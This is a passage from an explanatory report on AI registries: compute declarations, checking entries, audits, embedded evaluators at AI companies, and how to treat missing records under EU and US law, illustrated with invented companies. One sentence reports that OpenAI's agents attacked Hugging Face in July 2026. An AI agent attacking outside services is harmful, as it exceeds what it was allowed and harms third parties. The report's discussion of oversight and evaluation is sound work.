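The most useful field is probably the list of what Halden left out, provided it includes amounts. Officials who count abandoned runs can then add the 1.4 × 10^25 without asking Halden for a new declaration. If the rules change, staff can also use the list to recalculate old totals. To make the list easier to keep, developers could skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together make up less than 20% of the compute, as Erben and colleagues suggest. A registry could allow this only for models well above or below a threshold, because close to one, the practice text in Tarn's example could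 decide which side a model falls on.

The planned and final compute figures need separate dates. Erben and colleagues recommend a first notice when the developer decides how much compute to allocate, a fuller one when training ends and a third when the model is final. Halden's dates also show that fine-tuning took place after the chemistry test.

The *Model Documentation Form* names the company but no individual. A named person would give the registry's staff someone to ask about the calculation, and should make a careless estimate less likely. That person should keep the supporting records, including the chips used in each phase and their measured utilisation. Erben and colleagues would accept cluster-wide averages, because with 100,000 chips something fails about every half hour and logs for each chip would be unmanageable.

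### How outsiders estimate undeclared compute

Many developers don't publish a compute figure, so outsiders have to estimate it from whatever is known. Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the research group does this for its public database of AI models. The group uses the same two calculations as developers, but prefers the architecture method when it has enough information, because outsiders usually have to guess the utilisation.

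OpenAI reported training a version of its image model ImageGPT for roughly 2,500 V100-days (days of use of one Nvidia V100 chip), but did not give the number format or the utilisation. To estimate the compute, Epoch AI assumed 16-bit numbers, which give a peak speed of 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and a utilisation of 30%. This gives 2,500 × 86,400 × 1.25 × 10^14 × 0.3, or about 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

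When a developer has disclosed almost nothing, Epoch AI can estimate training compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits a curve relating scores to compute across models whose compute is known, then uses the curve to estimate how much compute a model with the observed scores would probably have needed. The estimate is steadier when it draws on many benchmarks and compares the model only with others trained about as efficiently. A developer that found a much better training method would still appear to have used more compute than it did. Because the estimates are derived from scores, they are unsuitable for studying how compute affects scores, and Epoch AI labels them so that researchers can exclude them.

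Epoch AI gives each database entry one of three confidence levels, each with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. The table shows these ranges for a model with an estimated training compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

| Level | Margin | Range for an estimate of 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times higher or lower | 1.7 × 10^25 to 1.5 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10 times higher or lower | 5 × 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 |
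| Speculative | 31 times higher or lower | 1.6 × 10^24 to 1.6 × 10^27 |

Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for GPT-4 speculative because it relies on second-hand reports about the chips and the length of training. With that much uncertainty, the example in the table could be far below the European threshold or far above New York's. The label depends on the least certain of three values (compute, parameters and the size of the training data), so the compute estimate may be more certain than the label suggests.

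Outsiders can estimate training compute much more accurately when they know the hardware. If Tarn had declared nothing, but reporters had learned that it used 10,000 chips of a known type for 90 days, assuming the usual utilisation of 30–50% would give an estimate of between 2.3 × 10^25 and 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP.

Outside estimates may also use different counting rules. Epoch AI includes the compute of any pre-trained model that a developer builds on and records fine-tuning separately. Its figure for Tarn Contracts would therefore include Halden's 2.1 × 10^26, while the Commission would consider only the compute Tarn added. A registry that stores outside estimates should keep them apart from developers' declarations and record the counting rules used for each estimate.

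## Checking whether entries are complete and true

A registry's staff can check an entry in five steps. It makes sense to start with the one that takes the least work, since a program can reject a badly filled-in form in a second, whereas an inspection may take several experts weeks.

| Step | What staff compare | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Form | Each field with its own rule: filled in, right type, permitted value | Any false value of the right type |
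| 2. Consistency within a record | The fields of one record with each other | Wrong figures that fit together |
| 3. Agreement between records | The developer's records with each other | A mistake that the developer makes in every record |
| 4. Agreement with outside evidence | The entry with independent tests, contracts, news reports or a cloud company's bills | Errors about things that outsiders cannot observe |
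| 5. Inspection | The entry with the developer's logs, weights and staff | Whatever the inspectors overlook or may not examine |

### One faulty entry, step by step

Suppose Halden Labs makes several honest mistakes in its first filing for the invented Model A. Step one rejects the chemistry record because someone typed "82 percent" into a field that takes a number from 0 to 1. Halden changes the value to 0.82 and refiles the record.

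At step two, a program multiplies the chips, days, peak speed and utilisation in the compute declaration and gets 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, but Halden has entered a total of 2.1 × 10^25. The mistyped exponent puts the model below New York's threshold. If Halden had also typed 5,000 chips instead of 50,000, the totals would have matched and the program would have missed both mistakes.

At step three, staff compare dates. The chemistry record names the released version, V-101, and gives the test date as 20 February, but according to the compute declaration, fine-tuning continued until 25 February, so V-101 did not exist on the day of the test. Halden replies that the last few days of training only made the model politer, and leaves the score unchanged. At step four, in May, an independent laboratory puts the same 500 questions to V-101, and the model answers 71% correctly, which shows that Halden was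 wrong.

The record of the safety test, on fixing failed laboratory procedures, passes all four steps. Every field has an answer and the figures agree. The score without safeguards is 41%, well under the 60% that would have worried Halden. No outsider can repeat the test, because Halden has kept the questions private and nobody else has the copy of Model A without refusal training.

In September, inspectors read the test log at Halden's office. On 68 of the 200 questions, all five of the model's attempts stop at exactly 800 tokens, although the record gives the limit as 8,000. Somebody had left a zero out of a settings file, and the harness marked the unfinished answers wrong. When the inspectors rerun the 68 questions with the declared limit, the model solves 44 of them. Its total rises from 82 to 126 out of 200, or 63%, which is above Halden's own threshold for concern.

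Anyone reading the entry in August would have seen a safety record marked as valid. A registry should therefore show which steps each record has passed and when, since "validated" alone might only mean that a program found no empty fields.

### What a program can check

Batzner and colleagues describe two tools that check records in Every Eval Ever, the shared format for test results. Contributors can run a validator on their own computers, and a bot runs fuller checks on submissions to the shared collection. The validator checks that required fields are present, that each field holds the right type of data, that fields limited to a fixed list contain only values from that list, and that the parts of a record are consistent with each other. The bot also checks that every file the record refers to has arrived. A maintainer then reviews the submission.

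When a new record has the same model, benchmark, metric and evaluator as an existing one, the bot warns of a likely duplicate but does not reject the record. This is sensible, because a laboratory that honestly repeats a test produces such a record. LLaMA 65B's two MMLU scores do not trigger the warning because their records name different harnesses. If somebody filed a third score without naming the harness, the validator would issue a warning, accept the record and mark the harness field as absent.

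The validator cannot check whether a score is true, so 0.92 would pass as easily as 0.82. Batzner and colleagues give the example of a contributor who copies results from a public ranking of AI agents. The records pass validation, but the developers of one agent object that the people behind the ranking used an outdated harness. Both sides agree on what every field should contain, so software has no error to detect. The maintainers would keep the disputed record, mark it as disputed and invite the developers to file a new one.

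### Zeros, "N/A" and boilerplate

Compulsory fields can make a registry less accurate. If a registry refused every test result without a temperature setting, filers who had not recorded it would have to find it, give up or invent a number. Zero is the easiest number to invent and also a common real setting, so staff could not tell which zeros were invented, and a blank field would have been more useful to them.

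Software can also introduce false zeros. Every Eval Ever has converters, which are programs that translate other formats. If a question has no numeric score, one of these converters writes a score of 0.0 and marks the answer wrong, so the model appears to have failed the question.

"N/A" is ambiguous, because it can mean not applicable, not available or no answer. Boilerplate is the hardest kind of incomplete entry to catch, because a sentence such as "the model may make mistakes" fills the field for known weaknesses but is true of every model.

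The designer can reduce all of this in a few ways:

- The form treats "not recorded" and "withheld" as full answers, so an honest filer has no reason to invent a value.
- The registry reads settings directly from the harness's configuration file, so nobody has to remember or retype them.
- A program queries implausible values. A model that guessed at random on 100 questions with four options each would get none right about three times in ten trillion, so a score of exactly zero on such a test almost certainly comes from a fault.
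- The field for weaknesses asks for a real prompt and the model's bad reply, and a program alerts staff when a developer files the same paragraph for several models.

None of this stops a filer who is determined to lie, but most bad entries probably come from people in a hurry.

### Hashes and signatures

A hash or digital signature can protect a record only once the record exists. To sign a file, the developer's software combines the file's hash with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the secret key signed that exact file. Every Eval Ever uses a simpler safeguard. A record that links to a file of individual answers can include that file's hash and number of rows, so a reader can tell if somebody has replaced or shortened the file.

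In the invented example, Halden filed the hash of its safety log in March but did not file the log itself, because the questions in it could help an attacker. When the inspectors recomputed the hash in September, it matched, so they could be confident that they were reading the original log. The score was still wrong, because the harness had mismarked the answers before anyone computed the hash.

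Hashes would be more useful if the harness filed one automatically at the end of every run. A developer that ran a test six times and reported the most convenient result would then have six hashes on file. The developer could still switch off the filing, though, and only someone with access to its computers would be likely to find out.

### Scoring and drafting cards with language models

Reading thousands of model cards is slow, so researchers have tried using language models to do it. In AI Transparency Atlas, Mamirov and colleagues divide the contents of a good card into topics, and a program searches the web for a model's public documents on each one. Three language models separately label the results as detailed, mentioned or absent, and the majority decides. The program adds up the points, with safety tests worth 25% and hardware, software and energy use together worth 5%. It scored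 50 models for less than $3.

xAI, Microsoft and Anthropic reached about 80%, and most developers were below 60%. Deceptive behaviour cost the models 148 points, more than any other topic. It is worth 4 points per model, so 50 models could lose at most 200, and about three quarters of the available points were missing. For a regulator deciding whom to write to first, that is a lot of information for three dollars.

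But the score measures how much a developer has written. Halden's safety record would earn "detailed" for its limits, working hours and scores, even though its main score was 22 points too low. A label of "absent" may also mean only that the search missed a document. Mamirov and colleagues say they validated the pipeline on several kinds of model. This suggests that it can handle varied documents, but it doesn't show that its labels match a careful reader's. Their paper would also fail step two, because its text gives the number of topics as 23 and its table lists 36.

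Language models can also write the cards. *MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how well they do this, using reference cards for 2,541 models and datasets, each built from a research paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page. One language model picked out the relevant passages, three others wrote drafts, and an editor model merged the drafts and checked them against the sources. Ten models then wrote the same cards from the research paper alone, and language models scored the results from 1 to 5.

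| Model | Share of the reference card's fields it filled in | Quality of its model cards |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 79% | 4.55 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 22% | 4.28 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 73% | 3.94 |

A registry that counted filled fields would rank Gemma's cards far above GPT-5-Mini's, although the judges rated what GPT-5-Mini did write more highly. Even the best model left out 21% of the fields. Adding the code repository and the Hugging Face page to its input made almost no difference, so it was omitting facts already in its input. Its lead may be somewhat inflated, because the same model picked the passages for the reference cards and one of the three judges comes from the same model family.

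The study also gives a reason to distrust majority votes. The three drafting models agreed most closely on fields such as ethical considerations, which Zhang and colleagues attribute mainly to a lack of evidence in the sources. Agreement between models may therefore only reflect missing information. Human reviewers can disagree too. Two annotators scored the same 100 reference cards from one of the editor models, and their averages were about 4.5 and 3.7.

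A drafted card can be well written, complete and faithful to its source but still be wrong if the source is. A model given Halden's internal test report in March would have copied the 41% correctly. Zhang and colleagues recommend treating generated cards as preliminary drafts for people to review. Their drafting models also attach a supporting quotation and a confidence score to each field. A registry could accept drafted cards if the filer keeps those quotations and a named employee confirms each field. The employee should write the section on known weaknesses, because a developer's research paper may well omit them.

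### Audits and official powers

Steps four and five need people with the right to inspect the evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), the Carnegie Endowment's report on California's SB 53, explains that the law relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, because they hold most of the expertise, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. The other laws now in force or on the way give officials very different means of verifying claims.

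New York's research centre has the least information to work with. Engadget noted that it can study only what the companies disclose publicly. It could test Model A through Halden's online service, but it could not ask for the safety log.

The European Commission's AI Office can go much further. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a site run by the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the Office has been able since 2 August 2026 to request documents, get access to a model to test it, and require the developer to correct any problems it finds. In serious cases it can ask for the model's withdrawal from the market. An inaccurate answer to a request can itself lead to a fine. In practice the Office prefers to start with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, and will use its formal powers if these do not resolve its concerns.

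An Illinois law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026 requires large developers to pay for an independent audit of their compliance every year. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), this duty starts on 1 January 2028. The auditor must have suitable experience, receive all the necessary materials and follow the developer's security and confidentiality rules, according to another law firm, DLA Piper (2026). Cooley (2026) sees a shift from making companies document how they manage risk to making them show that their processes work. Checking that a process works is different from checking that a particular score is right. An auditor could, without opening the settings file, find that Halden has a sound testing procedure and followed it.

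An auditor the developer chooses and pays may also be reluctant to lose a client. One remedy is for the state to decide who qualifies as an auditor. In September 2026, The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reported that California's legislature had passed a bill under which the state would certify independent verification organisations by January 2028. DLA Piper describes a draft federal bill with a similar system of licences.

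Audits also vary in depth, and a registry should record how deep each one went. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four assurance levels, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checking designed to withstand deception. It found that even the best outside assessments at the time drew too little on non-public information, which auditors in older industries routinely use.

### Evaluators inside the companies

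That began to change in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI let outside evaluators work on their premises. Neither was legally required to, and each negotiated its own terms. The table gives three of the arrangements. The details for Anthropic come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, and those for OpenAI come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and the blogger thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the terms at length.

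| Evaluator | Access | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people, with about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture | Its findings, without approval; Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public |
| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of one risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
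| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask to redact confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

These teams could check information that a company will not publish. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic lists compute and training information among the facts it considers commercially sensitive. An on-site evaluator could confirm a compute declaration without publishing the figure. METR would probably have to use the hardware method, since it cannot examine the architecture.

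OpenAI's terms are tighter. Apollo Research may not publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can report that. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, objects in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Anthropic made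 the same point about standards in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

A case from November 2026 shows what this kind of access can add. In a public risk report that August, Anthropic had stated that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR read the private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that this version put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public sentence was defensible and would have passed the first four steps, but it gave readers the wrong impression of how close the figure was to two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but considered it plausible that the models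 had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The public can check very little of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that its staff had found most informative, and describes what is missing where it can. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes the work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details would help competitors go faster and so increase the risk that worried METR. This is a fair reason to keep the evidence from rivals, but a much weaker reason to keep it from a regulator with a duty of confidentiality. A registry could file the public report, list the redactions and let its own officials read the full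 version.

Access does not guarantee a thorough inspection either. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two METR staff and a researcher from another nonprofit spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reports that there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. The Next Web puts the cost at about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied. The model that did the analysis came from the same family as one involved in the attack.

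Singer, Ziosi and colleagues conclude that California will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem. Few people are qualified to do this work, and AI companies hire them. One member of the report's writing group has since moved to Anthropic, and one of its advisers has moved to OpenAI. A registry will therefore be able to inspect only a small share of its entries and will have to choose which ones.

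Staff should inspect some entries at random, as well as those that showed a mismatch at an earlier step. Halden's safety record showed no mismatch, so inspecting only mismatched entries would have missed the most serious error in the filing. If staff pick 5 entries out of 100 at random every year, an entry with a hidden error has a 5% chance of inspection in any one year and about 14% over three years. Staff could raise those odds for the safety records of the largest models and rely on the software to check most of the rest.

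## Deciding whether a missing record is a violation or an unknown

All of these checks require a filed record. When a record is missing, the developer may have broken the law, but it may equally have no duty to file, have until next year to file, or have filed in a part of the registry that the reader can't see. Officials who treat every missing record as a violation will accuse innocent companies, but ignoring all missing records gives developers a reason to file nothing.

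### Five questions about a gap

Staff can sort out most gaps by asking five questions:

1. Does a duty to file this kind of record exist?
2. Does the duty cover this model and this developer?
3. Has the deadline passed?
4. Could the developer have filed the record?
5. Is there an exemption, or did the developer file the record confidentially?

The gap is a violation only if the answers are yes, yes, yes, yes and no.

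Readers often expect to find records that no law requires anyone to publish. In the amended text of the AI Act reproduced by Osborne Clarke, the provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, but only has to give it to the authorities when they ask. The provider must also publish a summary of its training content. If a researcher finds neither document on Halden Labs' website, only the missing summary is a likely violation.

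Whether a missing record is a violation can depend on the date alone. If Halden had put Model A on the European market before August 2025, its summary would not be due until 2 August 2027, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026). A large developer with no New York disclosure statement in early December 2026 is not late, because the duty begins on 1 January 2027.

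Registry staff can easily forget to ask whether the developer was able to file, because they tend to assume that their own portal works. A registry should log its outages and the date each form became available, because three years later nobody will remember whether the site was down on the day a filing was due.

Outsiders can mistake a confidential registration for a missing one. Article 49 of the AI Act puts registrations for certain law enforcement, migration and border control systems in a non-public section of the EU database, which only the Commission and some national authorities can read. Systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, go into national registers instead. A journalist who searches the EU database for a police face recognition system and finds nothing has learned almost nothing about whether the police have registered one. Publishing the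 number of hidden entries would at least show readers how many they cannot see.

Exemptions cause the same confusion unless developers have to claim them on the record. EU providers that consider their systems not high-risk still have to do this. The Commission proposed dropping that duty and argued, in a presentation to member states in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2026), that the change would also protect exempt providers, since nobody could hold them accountable for failing to register. EDRi, a European network of digital rights groups, describes in *AI Omnibus* a letter in which 60 organisations, public authorities and individuals asked legislators to keep the duty as a safeguard for transparency.

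### Seven statuses

The answers lead to a status, which the registry shows in place of a blank. It needs seven of them.

| Status | When staff assign it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | The record is there and has passed the registry's checks | Halden's compute declaration for Model A (invented) |
| Defective | The record is there and has failed a check | Halden's safety record after the inspection in September (invented) |
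| Not yet due | The duty applies, but the deadline is still to come or nobody can file yet | A large developer's New York disclosure statement in December 2026 |
| Not applicable | No duty exists, or it does not cover this model or developer | Tarn Systems' New York disclosure statement, since its revenue is only $40 million (invented) |
| Withheld on a stated ground | The developer has the information and has given a reason for keeping it back | The questions in Halden's safety test (invented) |
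| Overdue | All five answers point to a violation | A training summary that Halden should have published in March (invented) |
| Applicability unknown | Staff cannot tell whether the duty covers the model or developer | A compute declaration for a model that may be above the threshold |

For each status, staff should record the date, the evidence and who assigned it. If the status is "applicability unknown", they should also record the fact that would settle it, such as whether training took more than 10^26 FLOP. Otherwise applicability is likely to stay unknown, because readers won't know what to look for.

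Staff should work through all five questions even if they cannot answer an early one. They may not know whether a duty covers a model, yet know that the portal was closed. The status is then "applicability unknown", but staff can still rule out a violation by the developer.

### What a gap means by default

Software answers most queries to a registry, so it needs a rule for missing facts, and database theory offers two. Under the closed-world assumption, which the computer scientist Raymond Reiter described in *On Closed World Data Bases* (1978), anything that does not follow from the database is false. For example, if a railway timetable shows no train at 9.15, there is no train at 9.15. Under the open-world assumption, anything that neither follows from the database nor contradicts it is unknown. A doctor should read a new patient's file this way, because a file that lists no allergies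 may belong to a patient who was never asked about them.

The closed-world rule is safe when the registry would certainly hold the fact if it were true. For example, the registry's own staff can use it to decide whether Tarn has filed a declaration, because they receive every filing. The public can use it too if New York keeps its published list of filers current, because a company that isn't on the list has not filed.

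The question "Did Tarn train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP?" needs the open-world rule, because Tarn can train a model without the registry having a record of it. The usual mistake is to check whether Tarn filed a record and treat the result as showing whether it trained the model. Software makes this mistake when it totals the compute of all models in a registry and counts each blank as zero.

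The closed-world rule can lead to a contradiction if the database contains an either-or statement. Suppose investigators establish that either Tarn or its supplier trained a certain model, but not which. The database does not show that Tarn trained it, so under the rule Tarn did not. The same reasoning rules out the supplier, and together the two conclusions contradict the investigators' finding.

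A registry therefore has to decide for each list whether a missing record counts by default as a violation or an unknown, and tell readers which. A heading such as "all disclosure statements received since 1 January 2027, updated daily" lets a reader draw conclusions from a missing name. The EU database's heading would have to mention the hidden section, the national registers and the older systems that nobody has to register.

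### Combining the answers

An open-world registry produces answers of "unknown", which staff have to combine with answers of "true" and "false". The logician Stephen Kleene gave rules for this in *Introduction to Metamathematics* (1952). If false counts as 0, unknown as ½ and true as 1, "A and B" takes the lower value, "A or B" takes the higher, and "not A" is 1 minus the value of A.

| A | B | A and B | A or B |
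|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown | True | Unknown | True |
| Unknown | False | False | Unknown |
| Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

An unknown matters only when it could change the result. If A is false, "A and B" is false whether or not B is true, so nobody needs to investigate B.

When a registry applies the rule "release only if all records are valid", staff should leave out records that are not applicable or not yet due. Otherwise the rule would block nearly every model, because a record that isn't applicable is not valid. Of the remaining records, valid ones count as true, defective and overdue ones as false, and those of unknown applicability as unknown. I would count a withheld record as true only if an official or an independent body has seen the information and accepted the ground for withholding it, and as unknown otherwise.

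| Invented case | Model card | Safety record | Compute declaration | All valid? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A at release in March | Valid | Valid | Valid | True |
| Model A after the inspection in September | Valid | Defective | Valid | False |
| Model B | Valid | Valid | Applicability unknown | Unknown |
| Model B with a faulty safety record | Valid | Defective | Applicability unknown | False |

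In the last case, staff can refuse the release without finding out anything about compute. In the case above it, the outcome depends on how the rule is worded. "Release only if all records are valid" blocks Model B, because "unknown" is not "true". "Block only if some record is invalid" allows its release, because "unknown" is not "false" either. The two rules are equivalent when every answer is yes or no, so a drafter may switch between them without noticing that the choice decides what happens to every model whose result is unknown.

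SQL, the standard language for querying databases, can leave models with blank fields out of search results. Suppose a registry holds 40 models, of which 12 have a declared compute above 10^26 FLOP, 21 have a lower figure and 7 have a blank. A search for models above 10^26 FLOP returns 12, and a search for models at or below it returns 21. Neither search returns the 7 undeclared models, which are probably the ones an official most wants to see.

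Kleene's rules also return "unknown" more often than they need to. "Model B is above 10^26 FLOP or it is not" must be true, but the rules return "unknown" because each half is unknown. When an "unknown" matters, staff should work out the result for each possible value of the missing information. If the result is always the same, they can use it.

### When the duty depends on the missing figure

The hardest cases are circular. A developer has to file if its training compute was above the threshold, but the registry would normally learn the compute from that filing.

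Suppose Tarn has declared no compute for Model B, and the staff have only an outsider's estimate of 6 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is good to within a factor of three, so the true figure probably lies between 2 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^26. Tarn's engineers know that it is 2.7 × 10^25. Tarn launched the model in Europe in October 2026 and brings it to New York in March 2027.

| Duty | Condition | What the estimate shows about Model B (invented) |
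|---|---|---|
| Notify the European Commission | More than 10^25 FLOP | Covered: the whole range is above the threshold |
| Publish a model report in New York | More than 10^26 FLOP | Unknown: the threshold falls inside the range |
| Register as a company in New York | More than 10^26 FLOP and more than $500 million in revenue | Not covered: Tarn's revenue is too low, whatever the compute |

The last row follows Kleene's rule that "unknown and false" is false. In the first row, the estimate is too rough to show how much compute Tarn used, but precise enough to show that Tarn had to notify the Commission. Tarn may have done so, and outsiders would not necessarily know, because these notices go to the Commission and not to the public. The Commission's staff can check, and if they find no notice, it is overdue. Tarn may argue that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk, but Article 52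 requires it to present that argument with the notice, not instead of it.

The staff can also estimate probabilities for the middle row. Suppose the range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure, and errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with overestimates and underestimates by the same factor equally likely. Model B would then have about a 22% chance of being above 10^26 FLOP and an over 99% chance of being above 10^25.

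European law creates a second circular dependency, in which a model's compute figure can decide whether its provider must write the document that would contain that figure. A provider that releases a model under a free and open licence, and makes public its weights, architecture and information on its use, does not have to draw up the technical documentation. The exemption does not apply if the model poses systemic risk, which the law presumes when training takes more than 10^25 FLOP.

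A lower threshold for a short notice, like the one-page version suggested earlier for developers near the line, helps only partly. Mistakes matter less at the lower threshold, but it will still be unclear whether some models are above it. A trigger that outsiders can see works better. The rules could require anyone who sells a general-purpose model to state whether it is above or below the threshold and how they know. A missing statement would then be a violation regardless of the model's compute. The duty to register systems that providers consider exempt already works this way for high-risk uses.

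The Commission can also designate a model that nobody has notified, because its power to designate models does not depend on compute.

### Acting before the status is settled

A registry should have separate fields for status, which describes what the staff know, and action, which describes what they do about it. Otherwise officials who want to act will be tempted to write "overdue" when they are only worried. An official can ask Tarn for its compute figure, or hold the release if the law allows it, while the status remains "applicability unknown". The EU's AI Office has powers of this kind over models, and the 2026 amendment also lets it investigate and inspect the AI systems it supervises, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Such powers would be of little use if officials had to establish a violation before using them.

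Whether to act depends on how likely a violation is and on what each kind of mistake would cost. Let *p* be the probability of a violation. It makes sense to act if:

*p* × cost of a missed violation > (1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong accusation

For Model B in New York, *p* is about 0.2 if the staff have looked for a report on Tarn's website and found none. If missing a violation does 10 units of harm and wrongly accusing Tarn does 1, the left side is 0.2 × 10 = 2 and the right side is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. The staff should therefore act, even though Tarn is four times as likely to be innocent as guilty.

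With these costs, acting is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. In general, the break-even point is the cost of a wrong accusation divided by the sum of that cost and the cost of a missed violation. The cost of a mistake depends heavily on the action, so a registry should calculate a separate break-even point for each action. The costs in this table are invented, and a missed violation again costs 10.

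| Action | Cost if Tarn had no duty | Worth taking if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Send a letter asking for the figure | 0.1 | 1% |
| Make a formal demand, with a deadline | 1 | 9% |
| Hold the release | 5 | 33% |
| Name Tarn publicly as a violator | 20 | 67% |

At 20%, the staff should write to Tarn, and a formal demand is justified too, but they should not hold the release.

The rule assumes that each action prevents the whole loss. Tarn can ignore a letter, so for a letter the staff should multiply the left side by the chance that it works. The bigger weakness is that the loss figures are mostly guesses. A wrongly accused company will complain loudly, whereas a missed violation may never be discovered, so officials who set the figures from experience will probably overestimate the harm of wrong accusations. Writing the figures down in advance at least lets someone else object to them.

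### Whether to presume a violation

Instead of estimating compute itself, a registry could presume that a developer that has declared nothing is in breach until it shows otherwise. Tarn knows its own compute and could prove it in an afternoon, while an outsider may work for weeks and still be wrong by a factor of three. If the registry only marks a silent developer "applicability unknown", the developer that cooperates least gets the mildest treatment.

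A developer's silence is also evidence, at least after somebody has asked it a question. Suppose that 90% of developers below the threshold answer a letter within a month, but only 40% of those above it do. Developers above the threshold are then six times as likely to stay silent, 60% against 10%. Before the letter, the probability that Model B was above 10^26 FLOP was 20%, or odds of 1 to 4. After a month without a reply, the odds are 6 to 4, a probability of 60%. Under the invented costs, this is high enough to hold the release but not to name Tarn in public.

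Parts of the AI Act already put the burden of proof on the provider. A provider that disputes the presumption of systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP must substantiate its case, and the Commission rejects arguments that fall short. But that presumption of risk is based on an established amount of compute, whereas presuming the compute itself would be based only on a missing record.

Presuming that a missing record is a violation would be unfair to many developers. A company well below the threshold has no duty to file and may not have kept a careful calculation of its compute. Presuming it guilty would in effect require every developer to file, although the legislature decided that only a few should have to. The burden would be heaviest for small companies and for efficient ones, because outside estimates based on test scores tend to overstate how much compute efficient companies use.

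Another principle is that an accuser ordinarily has to prove the accusation. New York's statute partly follows it, since the AI office may impose penalties for a missing disclosure statement only after notice and a hearing.

Even the inference from silence can be wrong. Tarn's true figure of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP would show that its model is below New York's 10^26 threshold, but it would also confirm that Tarn owed the European Commission a notice. Its lawyers may well have told it to say nothing. New York's staff would then take the silence as a sign that the model is above 10^26 FLOP, when the actual reason is the missed filing in Brussels.

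I think the best solution is to separate the two burdens that the presumption combines. Staff with reasonable outside evidence that a duty may apply should be able to make the developer produce the compute figure, but they should still have to prove the violation. If the developer ignores a lawful demand, it has broken a duty that has a clear deadline and applies regardless of its compute, so staff can mark the answer overdue without knowing anything more about the model.

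In the invented case, the entry would then develop like this:

| Date in 2027 | What happens | Status of the New York model report | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March | Staff find no report and an outside estimate of 6 × 10^25 FLOP | Applicability unknown | Letter to Tarn |
| 8 April | Tarn has not replied | Applicability unknown | Formal demand, due on 10 May |
| 7 May | Tarn files a figure of 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP, with its chip records | Not applicable | None |

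If the staff had written "overdue" in March, the registry would have published a false statement about Tarn for two months.

### The EU database that is not ready

The five questions are harder to apply to a real case, Tarn's program for ranking job applications. The program has been on sale in Germany since October 2026 but is not in the EU database of high-risk systems. The amendment that postponed the rules on such systems to 2 December 2027 did not expressly postpone the duty to register, so it may not explain the missing record.

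The trouble is that the AI Act's later date for high-risk systems does not cover registration. Under Article 113, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 unless the article gives another date. The later date covers Sections 1 to 3 of the chapter on high-risk systems, with one small exception, and the table of contents on the European Commission's *Annex 8* page shows that registration is in Section 5. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026), confirms that obligations the amendment does not specifically address keep their dates. Digital Policy Alert's database entry, *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*, likewise records that the duty "formally remains applicable" from 2 August 2026.

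Yet there was no database to register in. On 28 July 2026, Henning's *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027* (Euractiv, 2026) reported that the Commission would not set up the database until the second half of 2027, and that companies might still have to register by 2 August 2026. The Commission does not seem to have responded publicly on this point.

A duty to register clearly exists, but it is much less clear whether it covers Tarn's program. Article 49 applies to "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", and the annex lists software that filters job applications. But Article 6(2), which makes the systems in the annex high-risk, does not apply until 2 December 2027, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026). On one reading, no system in the annex is legally high-risk until then, so the duty does not yet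 cover any of them. On the other, the duty already applies because the annex names the systems and no further classification is necessary.
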